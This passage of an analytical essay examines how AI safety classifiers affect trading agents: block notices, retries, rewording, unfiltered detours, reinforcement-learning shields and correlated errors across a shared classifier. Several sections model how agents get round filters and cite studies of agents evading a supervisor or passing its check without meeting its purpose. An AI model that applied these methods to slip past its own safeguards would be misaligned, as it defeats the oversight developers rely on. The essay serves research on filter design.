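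Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June and apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason. The company revised the system card the next day.

The change may have increased false blocks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. By September, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the categories with low volumes of false positives, so any increase may have been small or short-lived. The company published no false-positive rate from before or after the change, so the effect of disclosure on false blocks is unknown.

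### Who learns of a block today

Users of Anthropic's apps now see a notice when the model switches and a label showing which model answered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request that would have switched models then pauses the conversation instead. If an agent's session pauses and nobody is watching, its counterparty receives nothing.

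A developer's program gets more detail but has to check the response for it. If the filter blocks a request before the model has written anything, the response is empty but its status code indicates success. A program that checks only for errors could mistake the block for an empty message. The policy areas the response may name are cyber harm, biological harm, frontier AI development, extraction of the model's reasoning, and a general category for other harms.

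Sometimes the response names no category. According to Anthropic, this is normal and permanent for refusals that fit none of the named areas. But *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the model's own refusals can have the same "refusal" label. Without a category, the program may be unable to tell whether the filter stopped the agent or the agent declined.

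Switches to another model can also be easy to miss. In the launch version that Bricken and colleagues describe, if the block came before the first word, a program streaming the answer got no signal during the stream and had to check the usage record at the end. Anthropic now puts a marker at the start of such an answer. But for about an hour after a switch, later requests in the conversation can go straight to the weaker model without a marker, so the program again has to check the usage record.

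If a firm runs several agents in one session, only the agent that triggered the filter switches to a weaker model. A purchasing agent might therefore rely on another agent's market analysis with no indication that a weaker model wrote it, unless the firm's software passes that information on.

Other companies' software can preserve these details. AWS returns the category and explanation through Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool passes the category to whoever is testing the model. All these signals go to the organisation using the model, not to the firm on the other side of a negotiation.

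Protocols for communication between agents don't fill this gap. Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets an agent mark a task it has received as "rejected" or "failed" and attach a message, but version 0.3, released that year, had no standard field for a safety filter's verdict. If a wholesaler's filter stops a reply, the wholesaler's software could still mark the task as "rejected" or "failed". But if the buyer's filter stops the opening request, the wholesaler never receives a task to mark.

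### Proof that a block happened

None of these signals gives proof to a counterparty. Anthropic issues a credit token after some blocks so that a developer pays less to retry on another model. According to Bricken and colleagues, the token at launch worked only for five minutes and within the organisation and workspace that sent the original request. A buyer could forward the token to a wholesaler, but the wholesaler couldn't use it to check anything.

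A more useful record would include the time, the verdict, the category and a cryptographic hash of the blocked message. A hash is a short string calculated from a text, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. If the model provider signed the record, the wholesaler could confirm, without seeing the buyer's prices, that the provider's filter had blocked a message. In a dispute, the buyer could show the message to an arbitrator, who would recalculate the hash and check that the message was the promised schedule.

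Someone other than the buyer has to sign the record, because a buyer that runs its own filter could sign a record of a block that never happened. The arbitrator would also have to check for trigger words the buyer had deliberately added. Chua and colleagues specify a similar log for their game-playing program, recording each proposed action with the filter's decision and the action that took effect. Researchers can use the log to audit the filter, but an opponent would still need a reason to trust whoever keeps it.

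An honest firm may not want to show the record of a block if the category listed makes the firm look guilty. In the earlier example, a misleading-statement notice meant a 91 percent chance that the output was prohibited. But if every block produces a record, a firm that stays silent and shows no record will look as though it never tried to send anything. To avoid that suspicion, the firm may have to show the record and be suspected of producing a prohibited output.

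## How agents adapt to a filter's known errors

In most of the calculations so far, a firm decides what to send and the filter determines what gets through. An agent that knows how its filter errs can also resend a blocked message, reword it, ask for more than it wants, or use a route that has no filter. Honest firms have reason to do all of these, because they lose deals when the filter wrongly blocks their messages.

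### Trying again

If a filter's errors are independent across attempts, an agent can eventually get a message through by resending it, whether or not the message is permitted. Suppose α is 5 percent, d is 70 percent, and the filter judges each attempt separately.

| Attempts allowed | Permitted offers stopped | Prohibited offers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 34% |
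| 10 | almost none | 3% |

If the errors are persistent, the top row applies however often the agent tries.

Charging for each block changes which agents retry. If getting an offer through is worth g, each block costs k, and the filter blocks prohibited offers with probability d, another attempt at a prohibited offer is worthwhile when (1 − d)g is greater than dk. With independent errors, a block doesn't change this comparison, so an agent that finds the first attempt worthwhile will keep trying until it succeeds. If g is $100 and the filter blocks 70% of prohibited offers and 5% of honest ones, an agent with a prohibited offer will retry only if k is below about $43, while an agent with an honest offer will retry if k is below $1,900.

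An agent often won't know which kind of error it faces. Suppose half of all blocks are persistent. After one block, an honest buyer's next attempt has a 47.5 percent chance of success, so retrying is usually worthwhile. After two blocks, the chance is only 4.5 percent, because two independent false blocks in a row are so unlikely that the text itself is almost certainly the problem. An agent with a prohibited offer learns less from a second block, and its chance of success falls only from 15 to 12 percent. Claude Code's rule of returning to the user after three consecutive blocks limits retries by both agents.

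### Rewording

If a filter keeps blocking an honest buyer's offer, the buyer has little choice but to reword it. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) study what happens when people change the features a classifier uses. In their example, a school favours children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents who learn this can fill their homes with books that nobody reads.

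The model is a game between Jury, who publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who sees it and can change his input from x to y at a cost of c(x, y). Jury wants to classify the original inputs correctly. Let f(y) be 1 if the classifier accepts y and −1 if it rejects it. Contestant chooses the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so he changes a rejected input whenever he can turn it into an accepted one at a cost of less than 2.

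With an output filter, the developer plays the role of Jury and the agent plays Contestant. The agent can reword an offer that the filter would have blocked so that it passes. This corrects the filter's mistake if the offer was permitted, but creates a missed block if it was prohibited. In both cases, the filter receives only the new wording.

Jury can respond by raising the bar. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with scores from 1 to 100, where everyone with at least 50 is qualified. Raising a score by three points takes as much effort as acceptance is worth, so people will raise it by one or two points but not by three. With the bar at 50, unqualified people who score 48 or 49 will raise their scores and be accepted. With the bar at 52, only people who really score 50 or more will reach it. The classifier then makes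 no mistakes, but qualified people with 50 or 51 have to raise their scores just to be accepted. Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 resembles a raised bar, and honest users just inside it are in the same position. If they can reword their requests, they have to do that extra work, and the counterparty may get a vaguer message.

How well Jury can do depends on the cost of changing an input. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient, nearly optimal method for "separable" costs, where changing x to y costs the larger of zero and c₂(y) − c₁(x), so the start and the destination contribute separately. The cost of owning more books is separable, for example, because going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. For general costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.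 *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a classifier that is only better than all its near neighbours is hard to find in general.

A developer can still favour features that are hard to change. A spammer, for example, can't easily remove a link to malware, because the message would then lose its purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. With even a small amount of gaming, their classifier was more accurate than a standard one, although they only roughly estimated how hard it was for spammers to change their messages. For a filter on purchase orders, the product, quantity and delivery address are probably harder to change than the wording around them.

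Hardt and colleagues point out that secrecy gives only limited protection, because outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies partial knowledge, where people know only how likely each of several classifiers is to be the one in use. The developer can truthfully rule out some of these classifiers, but finding the most useful set to leave in is NP-hard if people's beliefs can take any form.

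### When noise discourages rewording

Randomness can make a classifier more accurate when agents game it, though it only makes the classifier worse when they don't. Braverman and Garg show this with an example that closely fits a filter. Suppose half of all statements are permitted and half are prohibited, and the effort of making a prohibited statement look permitted cancels half the benefit of getting it through. If the filter passes everything that looks permitted, agents will reword every prohibited statement to get it through, and the filter will be right half the time. Blocking everything would also be right half the time.

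Now suppose the filter passes everything that looks permitted and a random half of what looks prohibited. Rewording raises the chance of getting through from 50 to 100 percent, but this benefit exactly equals the disadvantage of rewording, so no agent gains by doing it. Here α is zero, d is 50 percent, and the filter is right 75 percent of the time.

Braverman and Garg prove a general version of this for people who differ along one dimension. They define a classifier's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on changing their features. Under mild conditions on the costs, at least one of the most efficient classifiers gives nobody a reason to change their features, because changing any input into another costs at least as much as it raises the probability of acceptance.

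This condition is hard to meet for text because a language model can reword a message with very little compute. To meet it, a filter would have to treat nearly all wordings of the same request alike. Braverman and Garg also show that the best achievable efficiency never rises when changes become easier to make.

The accuracy measure also counts both kinds of error equally, and a developer worried about weapons would hardly accept passing half the prohibited requests in exchange for fewer reworded ones. Retries are another problem, because if the filter makes a new random decision each time, at least one of three attempts at a prohibited statement will succeed 87.5 percent of the time without any rewording. To prevent this, the filter would have to keep the same random decision for every attempt at the same request.

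The developer also has to keep its promise to randomise. Once agents stop rewording, the filter can identify prohibited statements exactly, and the developer is tempted to block them all. Agents that expect this will start rewording again. Braverman and Garg prove that any randomised classifier that beats the best fixed one has this weakness.

One proposal is to add noise to the classifier's inputs, since a developer can commit to this more easily than to ignoring a clear signal. In some examples, a fixed classifier with noisy inputs is more accurate than any fixed classifier with exact inputs, and it treats groups more equally when gaming is harder for some than for others. These examples show that some kinds of noise can help, but they give no reason to expect that a deployed filter's accidental errors are among them.

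### Overstating to offset a limit

Some safeguards reduce what an agent asks for instead of blocking it, and the natural response is to ask for more. Suppose the garden-centre chain bids for a load of fertiliser worth $200 to it, against a rival whose bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $300. A bid of b wins with probability b/300 and then earns 200 − b, so the best bid is $100, which earns $33.33 on average. But the chain's software limits its agent's bids to 40 percent of the value the manager enters. If the manager enters the true value, the agent bids $80 and earns $32 on average, so the manager does better by entering $250, which lets the agent bid $100.

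In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) derives this result, a report of 1.25 times the truth, from a general rule. The most a person can gain by misreporting to an agent is the value of the best action they could get from it by any report, minus the value of the action that follows an honest report. Dube calls this difference within-range regret, and honest reporting is optimal only when it is zero.

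It follows that a safeguard can't do all of these things at once:

- leave the honest user with something other than the best action,
- make honesty the best policy,
- keep the best action available through some report.

If telling the truth doesn't get a user the best action but a different report would, the user does better by lying. A strict limit of $40 on every bid avoids this problem by making the $100 bid impossible. The manager then has no reason to lie, but earns less.

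Dube measured the incentive by having 25 commercial language models from five providers bid in an auction like the one above. The software left bids up to 40 unchanged and kept only 40 percent of any amount above that. If a manager with a true value of 200 reported it honestly, a model that bids half the reported value would bid 100, and the software would reduce that to 64. To get a final bid of 100, the manager would have to report 380.

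For every model, some inflated report earned more than a truthful one, and the best reports averaged between 1.2 and 1.8 times the true value. With the seventeen models that bid identically, honest reporting lowered earnings by 5.79 on average, about 15 percent of what the best unlimited bids would have earned. Under a strict limit of 40, honest reporting did not lower earnings with any model, but the limit itself lowered them by 16.2 on average.

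The position of the safeguard also mattered. When Dube gave five models a menu of allowed bids and asked for the best one, four chose correctly after an honest report, so the manager had nothing to gain by lying. The fifth, GPT-4o, bid too high. Dube argues that safety filters on language models work the same way, and that users can gain by phrasing requests cleverly when the filter acts on finished outputs. The experiment doesn't test that, because Dube imposed the limit on bids rather than using any model's own safeguards. The software also tried 25 reports and recorded which gave the manager the highest payoff, so no person or model decided to lie.

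Random blocks can also lead honest firms to overstate their needs. Suppose a buyer needs 40 tonnes and places ten orders of four tonnes each. If its filter blocks an average of one order in ten, the buyer receives 36 tonnes on average. Placing eleven orders raises the average to 39.6 tonnes, but 31 percent of the time all eleven go through and the buyer has to pay for four tonnes it doesn't need.

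Dube's test for whether a safeguard keeps the best action available applies to one agent at a time, so it can miss harm to a pair. He uses a stag hunt with the same payoffs as the delivery scheme and a safeguard that turns stag into hare. If each agent expects the other to hunt hare, hare is its best reply and remains available, so the safeguard passes the test. But the agents can no longer both hunt stag, and the best total payoff falls from 8 to 6.

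### Moving to another route

An agent can also use a route that has no filter, for example by asking an employee to phone the wholesaler. Let g be the gain from getting an offer through, k the cost of a block, and c the extra cost of the detour. A prohibited offer earns (1 − d)g − dk on average on the filtered route and g − c on the other. The agent does better to switch when

c < d(g + k).

The detour must also be worth taking at all, so c has to be less than g. For a permitted offer, α replaces d.

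If g is $100, k is $20 and d is 70 percent, an agent with a prohibited offer will pay up to $84 for a detour. With α at 5 percent, an honest agent will pay up to $6. If the developer makes the filter stricter, so that d rises to 90 percent and α to 20 percent, the honest agent will pay up to $24 and the agent with the prohibited offer will pay anything under $100.

A stricter filter can therefore stop fewer prohibited offers in total. Suppose many agents have such offers, and their detour costs are spread evenly between $0 and $120. When d is 50 percent, half of the agents take the detour and the filter stops half of the remaining offers, or 25 percent of the total. When d is 70 percent, 70 percent take the detour and the filter stops 21 percent of the total. When d is 90 percent, agents whose detour costs less than $100 take it and the rest give up, so about 17 percent of the offers fail.

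This happens because cheap detours are common in the example. If every detour cost more than $100, nobody would switch, and raising d would always stop or deter more offers. The effect of a filter on one route therefore depends on what the other routes cost.

### What agents learn from blocks

An agent can also adapt without knowing that it has a filter. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Researchers call a filter on these actions a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two kinds of shield. One gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. An output filter is closer to the second kind.

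Whether the agent learns to avoid blocked actions can depend on whether its training software credits each result to the action the agent intended or the one that was executed. Suppose an offer for ammonium nitrate earns 10 if it arrives and nothing if the filter blocks it, which happens 30 percent of the time. An offer for another fertiliser always arrives and earns 8. If the filter reports its blocks, the software may credit results to the executed action. The agent then values the ammonium nitrate offer at 10, because it earned 10 every time it took effect, and keeps making it for an average of 7. If the filter blocks silently, the software may credit results to the intended action, and the agent learns the true average of 7 and switches to the offer that earns 8.

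Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed this adaptation in four learning algorithms that see which action took effect. In one test, the agent chose between a real task, where a supervisor could step in, and a simulated one, where nobody did. Both had a flaw that the agent could exploit for extra reward, earning 3 in the real task and 1 in the simulation. Doing the real task properly earned 2. If the supervisor predicted that the agent would exploit the flaw, it stopped the real task and the agent lost 3.

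| Algorithm | Treatment of interventions | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them | Tries to exploit the real task and is stopped |
| Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them | Tries to exploit the real task and is stopped |
| Empirical Sarsa | Expects them later but ignores them for the current action | Moves to the simulation and exploits that |
| Evolution strategies | Accounts for all of them | Earns the full reward of 3 |

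Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Empirical Sarsa's choice fits the switching condition above. The gain g is 3, a block is certain (d = 1) and carries a penalty k of 3, and the detour reduces reward by c = 2 because the simulation gives only 1. So c is well below d(g + k) = 6. The algorithm did not calculate this, and it ended up with less reward than if it had done the real task properly. Evolution strategies, which keep changes that raise total reward, produced an agent that passed the supervisor's check without meeting the check's purpose.

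An agent trained to disregard a filter may also disregard damage to its control over its own actions. In another test, the agent could pick up a small reward that made many of its later moves go wrong. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa took the reward, and the other two algorithms avoided it. All these tests used very small artificial worlds, and none of the four algorithms is a standard way of training language models, so the results show what can happen more than what current agents do.

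Penalizing an agent for each blocked move usually teaches it to avoid such moves, but it may later forget. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four hours and block disastrous moves, then trained a classifier to take over the blocking. In Pong, the classifier blocked every disastrous move and the agent mastered the game, but the agent still attempted a disastrous move about once in 80 games. The attempts ended when the researchers stopped the agent's learning and removed the randomness from its choices. The agent had been forgetting the penalty because it was so rarely penalized, and had to relearn it from time to time.

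In a harder game, an agent exploring at random eventually found errors in an early version of the classifier. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the failure rate by a factor of 20. An unchanged filter's error rates can therefore rise during an agent's training because the agent's behaviour shifts towards what the filter misses.

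### Relying on the filter

An agent that never experiences the consequences of a bad action may come to depend on the filter to block it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Their shield calculated how likely each move was to cause a collision within the next few steps, allowing for everything the other snake might do, and blocked moves that were too risky.

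Agents with a shield performed better during training in every case. In most experiments, however, they were less safe without the shield than agents trained without one, even when training penalized them for each blocked move. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield probably needs it in use as well. For a trading agent, turning off the filter or moving to a route without one would expose errors that nobody saw in training.

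Other results are more favourable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents kept much of their advantage after the researchers removed the shield, especially when it was phased out gradually. After gradual removal, agents still committed some violations, but considerably fewer than agents that had never had a shield. The shield had helped them reach a hard-to-find reward, so they had learned good behaviour that they could keep without it. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), unshielded agents reached a reasonable score but kept committing violations throughout training, while shielded agents scored well early. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that training with a filter makes agents less safe once the filter is removed.

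Most of these shields rest on a model of the game's rules, so they make fewer arbitrary mistakes than a text classifier. If a shield wrongly blocks an action, the agent may lose its best safe option, as *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns. If the false block persists during training, the action never takes effect, so the agent gets no evidence that the block was wrong. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating from the agent's experience, but improving it requires data on actions it doesn't allow, and collecting that data makes training less safe.

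A shield can also influence which equilibrium a group of agents learns. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024) describes two shields for a stag hunt on a grid. The strong one steers each agent towards the stag, makes it wait for its partner, and then has them hunt together. The weak one pushes an agent to hunt the stag only if the other agent is nearby, and otherwise leaves it free to explore. Both push towards joint stag, whereas a filter that blocks acceptances of the delivery scheme pushes towards hare, where each firm uses its own lorries. If the firms' agents learn from experience while such a filter is running, they may settle on hare and keep choosing it after the filter is fixed, because each agent's best reply to hare is also hare.

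### Habits and plans

A change in behaviour doesn't show whether the agent worked out what the filter does. If a buyer's agent stops mentioning ammonium nitrate, training may have made the words less likely because messages containing them earned less reward, or the agent may have read about the filter and chosen other words on purpose. The filter's score is the same in both cases. But if the developer corrects the filter, an agent with a trained habit will keep avoiding the words until further training changes the habit, while an agent that plans around the filter can change as soon as somebody tells it about the correction.

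Researchers could test for this difference by training an agent with a filter and then, without further training, telling it that the filter had changed. The announcement would be true in some runs and false in others. If the agent changed its behaviour to match the announcement, that would suggest planning rather than habit. Unchanged behaviour would suggest habit, but the agent might also have disbelieved the announcement, so the researchers would need to check that it acts on similar information in other tasks.

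Dube's study includes roughly half of this test. He told five models the exact formula that would reduce their bids and asked them to allow for it. None had trained with the limit, so they had to work out any adjustment on the spot. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted almost perfectly. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Grok 4.3 overcorrected, and an honest report then cost the user more than when the models weren't told about the limit. All five were instructed to allow for a simple formula, which is much easier than discovering a classifier's errors and planning around them unprompted.

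## Many agents behind one shared classifier

Claude Fable 5 normally comes with Anthropic's classifiers, so a buyer and a wholesaler that both build their agents on it also share a filter. Most calculations so far assume that filters err independently. Suppose instead that ten firms' agents send similar messages through one classifier, which wrongly blocks 5 percent of them. Whether the firms are better off when those blocks happen at the same time depends on how many of the ten have to act.

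### When it helps to fail together

The table gives the chance that a joint task fails. In the last column, the classifier blocks either all ten agents or none.

| Agents that must act | Independent blocks | Fully correlated blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 40% | 5% |
| At least 9 | 8.6% | 5% |
| At least 8 | 1.2% | 5% |
| At least 7 | 0.1% | 5% |

In both columns, the classifier blocks an average of 0.5 agents per attempt. Independent blocks are spread over more attempts, with fewer agents blocked in each, which suits a task that can succeed with two agents missing. A task that requires every agent fails if even one is blocked, so the group does better when the blocks are concentrated in the same few attempts.

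The ten-firm stag hunt succeeds only if every firm takes part. When blocks are independent, joint stag is an equilibrium only if α is at most about 3.1 percent. When blocks are fully correlated, a firm whose acceptance goes through knows that the other nine got through too, so it earns 4 for certain, compared with 3 from using its own lorries. A blocked firm falls back on its lorries and still earns 3. Joint stag is therefore an equilibrium at any α below 100 percent, and at 5 percent each firm averages 3.95. If a blocked firm has already given up its lorries and earns nothing, joint stag is an equilibrium only if 4(1 − α) ≥ 3, which limits α to 25 percent, compared with 2.8 percent under independent blocks.

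Sharing a classifier also changes the pricing game, in which each of the two wholesalers quoted above cost because the other's quote might not arrive. If α is 10 percent and the classifier always blocks both quotes or neither, any quote that arrives faces competition, so the price returns to $300. The buyer gets no quotes 10 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent before, but its average loss from the filter falls from $38 to $20. The wholesalers lose the $36 they were together making on average.

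Full correlation requires similar messages as well as a shared classifier, and agents built on the same model may well send similar messages. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. When players were rewarded for giving the same answer as another player, two copies of a model matched 72 percent of the time on average, and two people matched 31 percent of the time. When players were rewarded for giving different answers, the copies still matched 27 percent of the time, and people 3.5 percent. If firms told their agents to vary their wording to avoid tripping the filter together, the agents might all vary it in the same way.

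### A common shock

Partial correlation needs a model with both kinds of block. Let c be the probability that something stops every agent at once, such as a phrase in a standard order form that they all use. If that doesn't happen, the classifier stops each agent independently with probability e. Each agent's overall false-block rate is then

α = c + (1 − c)e.

The common shock accounts for a share c/α of an agent's blocks. Reliability engineers use a similar quantity, the beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines it as the probability that a common cause disables the other channels too.

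With α fixed at 5 percent, moving blocks from e to c has these effects on the ten agents:

| Common shock, c | Separate blocks, e | Failure if all 10 must act | Failure if 8 must act | Joint stag an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 40% | 1.2% | No |
| 1% | 4.0% | 34% | 1.6% | No |
| 2.5% | 2.6% | 25% | 2.7% | Yes |
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% | Yes |

The last column depends only on e. An agent whose action went through knows that no common shock occurred, so the chance that the other nine also got through is (1 − e)⁹. This means e replaces α in the earlier condition. With α at 5 percent, joint stag survives if c is at least about 1.9 percent. The same substitution works for the wholesalers' prices, since a seller cares how often its rival's quote fails when its own has arrived.

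### What a joint block reveals

Under a shared classifier, an agent's own blocks are evidence about other agents' blocks. Suppose that, for the two firms that exchange schedules every month, c is 1 percent, e is 4 percent, and the buyer also deliberately withholds its schedule in 5 percent of months. If the buyer's schedule is missing and the wholesaler knows nothing else, there is a 51 percent chance that the buyer withheld it. That chance falls to 18 percent if the wholesaler learns that the filter blocked its own schedule in the same month, and rises to 57 percent if it learns that its own schedule got through.

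If errors are fully correlated, the filter blocks both schedules or neither. When only one arrives in a month, the other must have been withheld, and the filter can't be blamed. A buyer also gains nothing by withholding during a joint block, because the wholesaler's schedule isn't arriving either. Shared errors can therefore make cheating easier to detect, provided each firm learns when its own messages are blocked and the two firms' messages are similar enough that the classifier blocks both or neither.

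Agents that can't tell a joint block from many separate defections may all retaliate at once. Suppose ten firms play tit-for-tat, each exchanging schedules with the other nine, forming 45 pairs. After one joint block, every firm has seen every partner defect, so they all withhold the next month and cooperation ends permanently in all 45 pairs. With α at 5 percent, this happens after 20 months on average. Under independent blocks, cooperation takes about 30 months on average to end permanently in each pair, and it ends at different times in different pairs.

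Other strategies do better with joint blocks than with separate ones. Two players using win-stay-lose-shift lose cooperation only in the month of the joint block. If each learns of its own blocks, their average rises from 2.78 to 2.90. Contrite players who learn of their own blocks also resume cooperating at once, because both make amends. If the blocks are silent, a single joint block ends their cooperation for good.

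Correlated blocks also help a group that punishes collectively. If all ten firms withhold for two months after any schedule goes missing, independent blocks trigger the punishment in 40 percent of normal months, and the firms spend about 45 percent of their time punishing. If the blocks are fully correlated, that share falls to 9 percent. If the firms can verify that the classifier stopped everyone, they can skip the punishment and lose only the blocked months. A public notice from the company that runs the classifier could be enough to verify this, although ordinary customers would have to trust that company's account of its own mistakes.

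### How often models fail together

Yang measured this on filters for agent actions, testing 174 fixed text patterns and four language models acting as judges on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them prohibited. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of the prohibited actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2 percent of cases, while 1.1 percent would be expected if their errors were independent. The fixed patterns and one of these judges both missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected from independent errors.

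Yang converts joint misses into an equivalent number of independent filters. By his stricter count, which treats a referral to a human as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.4 independent filters, while the patterns plus a judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. But the patterns alone missed 53 percent of the prohibited actions in a separate set of cloud and infrastructure actions. Yang detected no link between the patterns' errors and the judges', but he had too little data to establish independence. His tests also didn't include attackers who adapted to the filters.

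The judge pairs had a median correlation of 0.43 by the stricter count, on a scale from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (errors that always coincide). That figure comes from prohibited actions that got through, and false blocks may coincide more or less often. In the common-shock model, the correlation between two agents' blocks is c(1 − e)/α. If false blocks were as correlated as these misses and α were 5 percent, c would be about 2.2 percent and e about 2.9 percent. Joint stag would survive with ten firms, and a task that needs eight of the ten would fail 2.4 percent of the time, twice as often as under independence.

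Larger panels of judges also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine were right on another 290. A common shock would produce this excess of items at both extremes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

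The evidence on false alarms is less clear. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models picked out suspicious items in records of computer activity, and most false positives were flagged by only one or two of them. The models could choose from many items, so two of them were less likely to agree by chance than two filters that can only allow or block. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), pairs of models applying the same moderation policy usually reached the same decision. This agreement includes correct decisions, so it gives little indication of how often two models would wrongly block the same post.

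The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 models on question-answering. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This measure doesn't apply well to filters, because a filter can be wrong about a given message in only one way, so two filters that both err on it always agree. The relevant measure for filters is how often they err on the same message.

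Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but those errors may coincide more often. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) looks for a way to use models' ordinary answers to predict which models fail together. Tieman and Markou collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and compressed the answers in pairs, much as a computer makes a zip file. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They then removed the part of this similarity that shuffled copies of the texts could explain, leaving only the similarity due to the order of the characters.

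Pairs of models whose answers differed more by this measure shared fewer failures across ten separate benchmarks. The excess of shared wrong answers over chance fell by about half, from 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 in the most different. The rank correlation between difference and shared failures was −0.22 after controlling for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. When the researchers sorted the pairs by difference in meaning instead, the excess was about 0.14 in both the most similar and the most different groups.

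A developer could use such a test, rather than the company name, to choose a second classifier, although a correlation of −0.22 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Tieman and Markou tested models answering questions without tools, and left open whether combining dissimilar models makes a system more reliable.

Shared training data is one likely source of a common shock. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by the training sample from errors caused by randomness in the training procedure. Retraining on the same data with a new random seed can fix the second kind, which resembles e, but it can't fix a gap in the data, which resembles c. Suppose one permitted message in 1,000 is an order for ammonium nitrate. A training set of 1,000 random messages has a 37 percent chance of containing no such order, and every classifier trained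 on that set would then lack the evidence to recognise one as harmless. With 5,000 messages the chance is 0.7 percent. The paper proves that some problems do require extra training data, in an amount that grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the highest acceptable probability of joint failure.

### One change, many customers

A change to a shared classifier can also act as a common shock that lasts until the next change. For example, Anthropic's two documented updates to Fable 5's classifiers made fallbacks more common for harmless coding requests and rarer in biology. If a laboratory and its supplier both used the model, their failure rates would have changed together without either firm doing anything differently.

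If an update raises everyone's α, a wholesaler that judges its buyers against a fixed failure rate may mistake many honest ones for cheats at once. It could avoid most of these mistakes by comparing each buyer's failure rate with the average of the others, because the update raises both. The comparison would still be unfair to a buyer whose messages the update affected more than most, such as the only one that orders ammonium nitrate.

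In Yang's tests, both error rates differed substantially between two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 76 of 379 permitted actions (20 percent) and missed 21 of 560 prohibited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 raised only 4 false alarms but missed 95 prohibited actions. The model version may not be the only cause, since an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6, with differently worded instructions, produced just 6 false alarms.

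Such a change can also happen without the customer asking for it. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of his judges, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field in the response that recorded which model had answered. A firm that didn't save that field could not have known that its filter had changed.

### The monoculture debate

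Farmers who plant a single crop can lose everything to one disease, and critics of "algorithmic monoculture" see a similar danger when many organisations rely on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which Raghavan wrote with Hedden, describes the 2021 model and argues that the danger is smaller than critics suppose.

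In the 2021 model, two firms take turns hiring one candidate each. Each can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate one that both can use. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that in some cases each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, even though the average quality of the two hires would be higher if both firms used their own. This can happen because two independent rankings contain more information than one ranking used twice.

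Something similar can happen with filters. Suppose ten firms can each use their own classifier, with independent errors and an α of 5 percent, or a shared one with an α of 4 percent that blocks all its users together. The shared classifier stops fewer of each firm's messages, but a task that needs eight of the ten firms fails 4 percent of the time if they all use it, compared with 1.2 percent if they all use their own. Once all ten share it, no single firm can reduce that risk by switching to its own, because the shared classifier would still block the other nine together.

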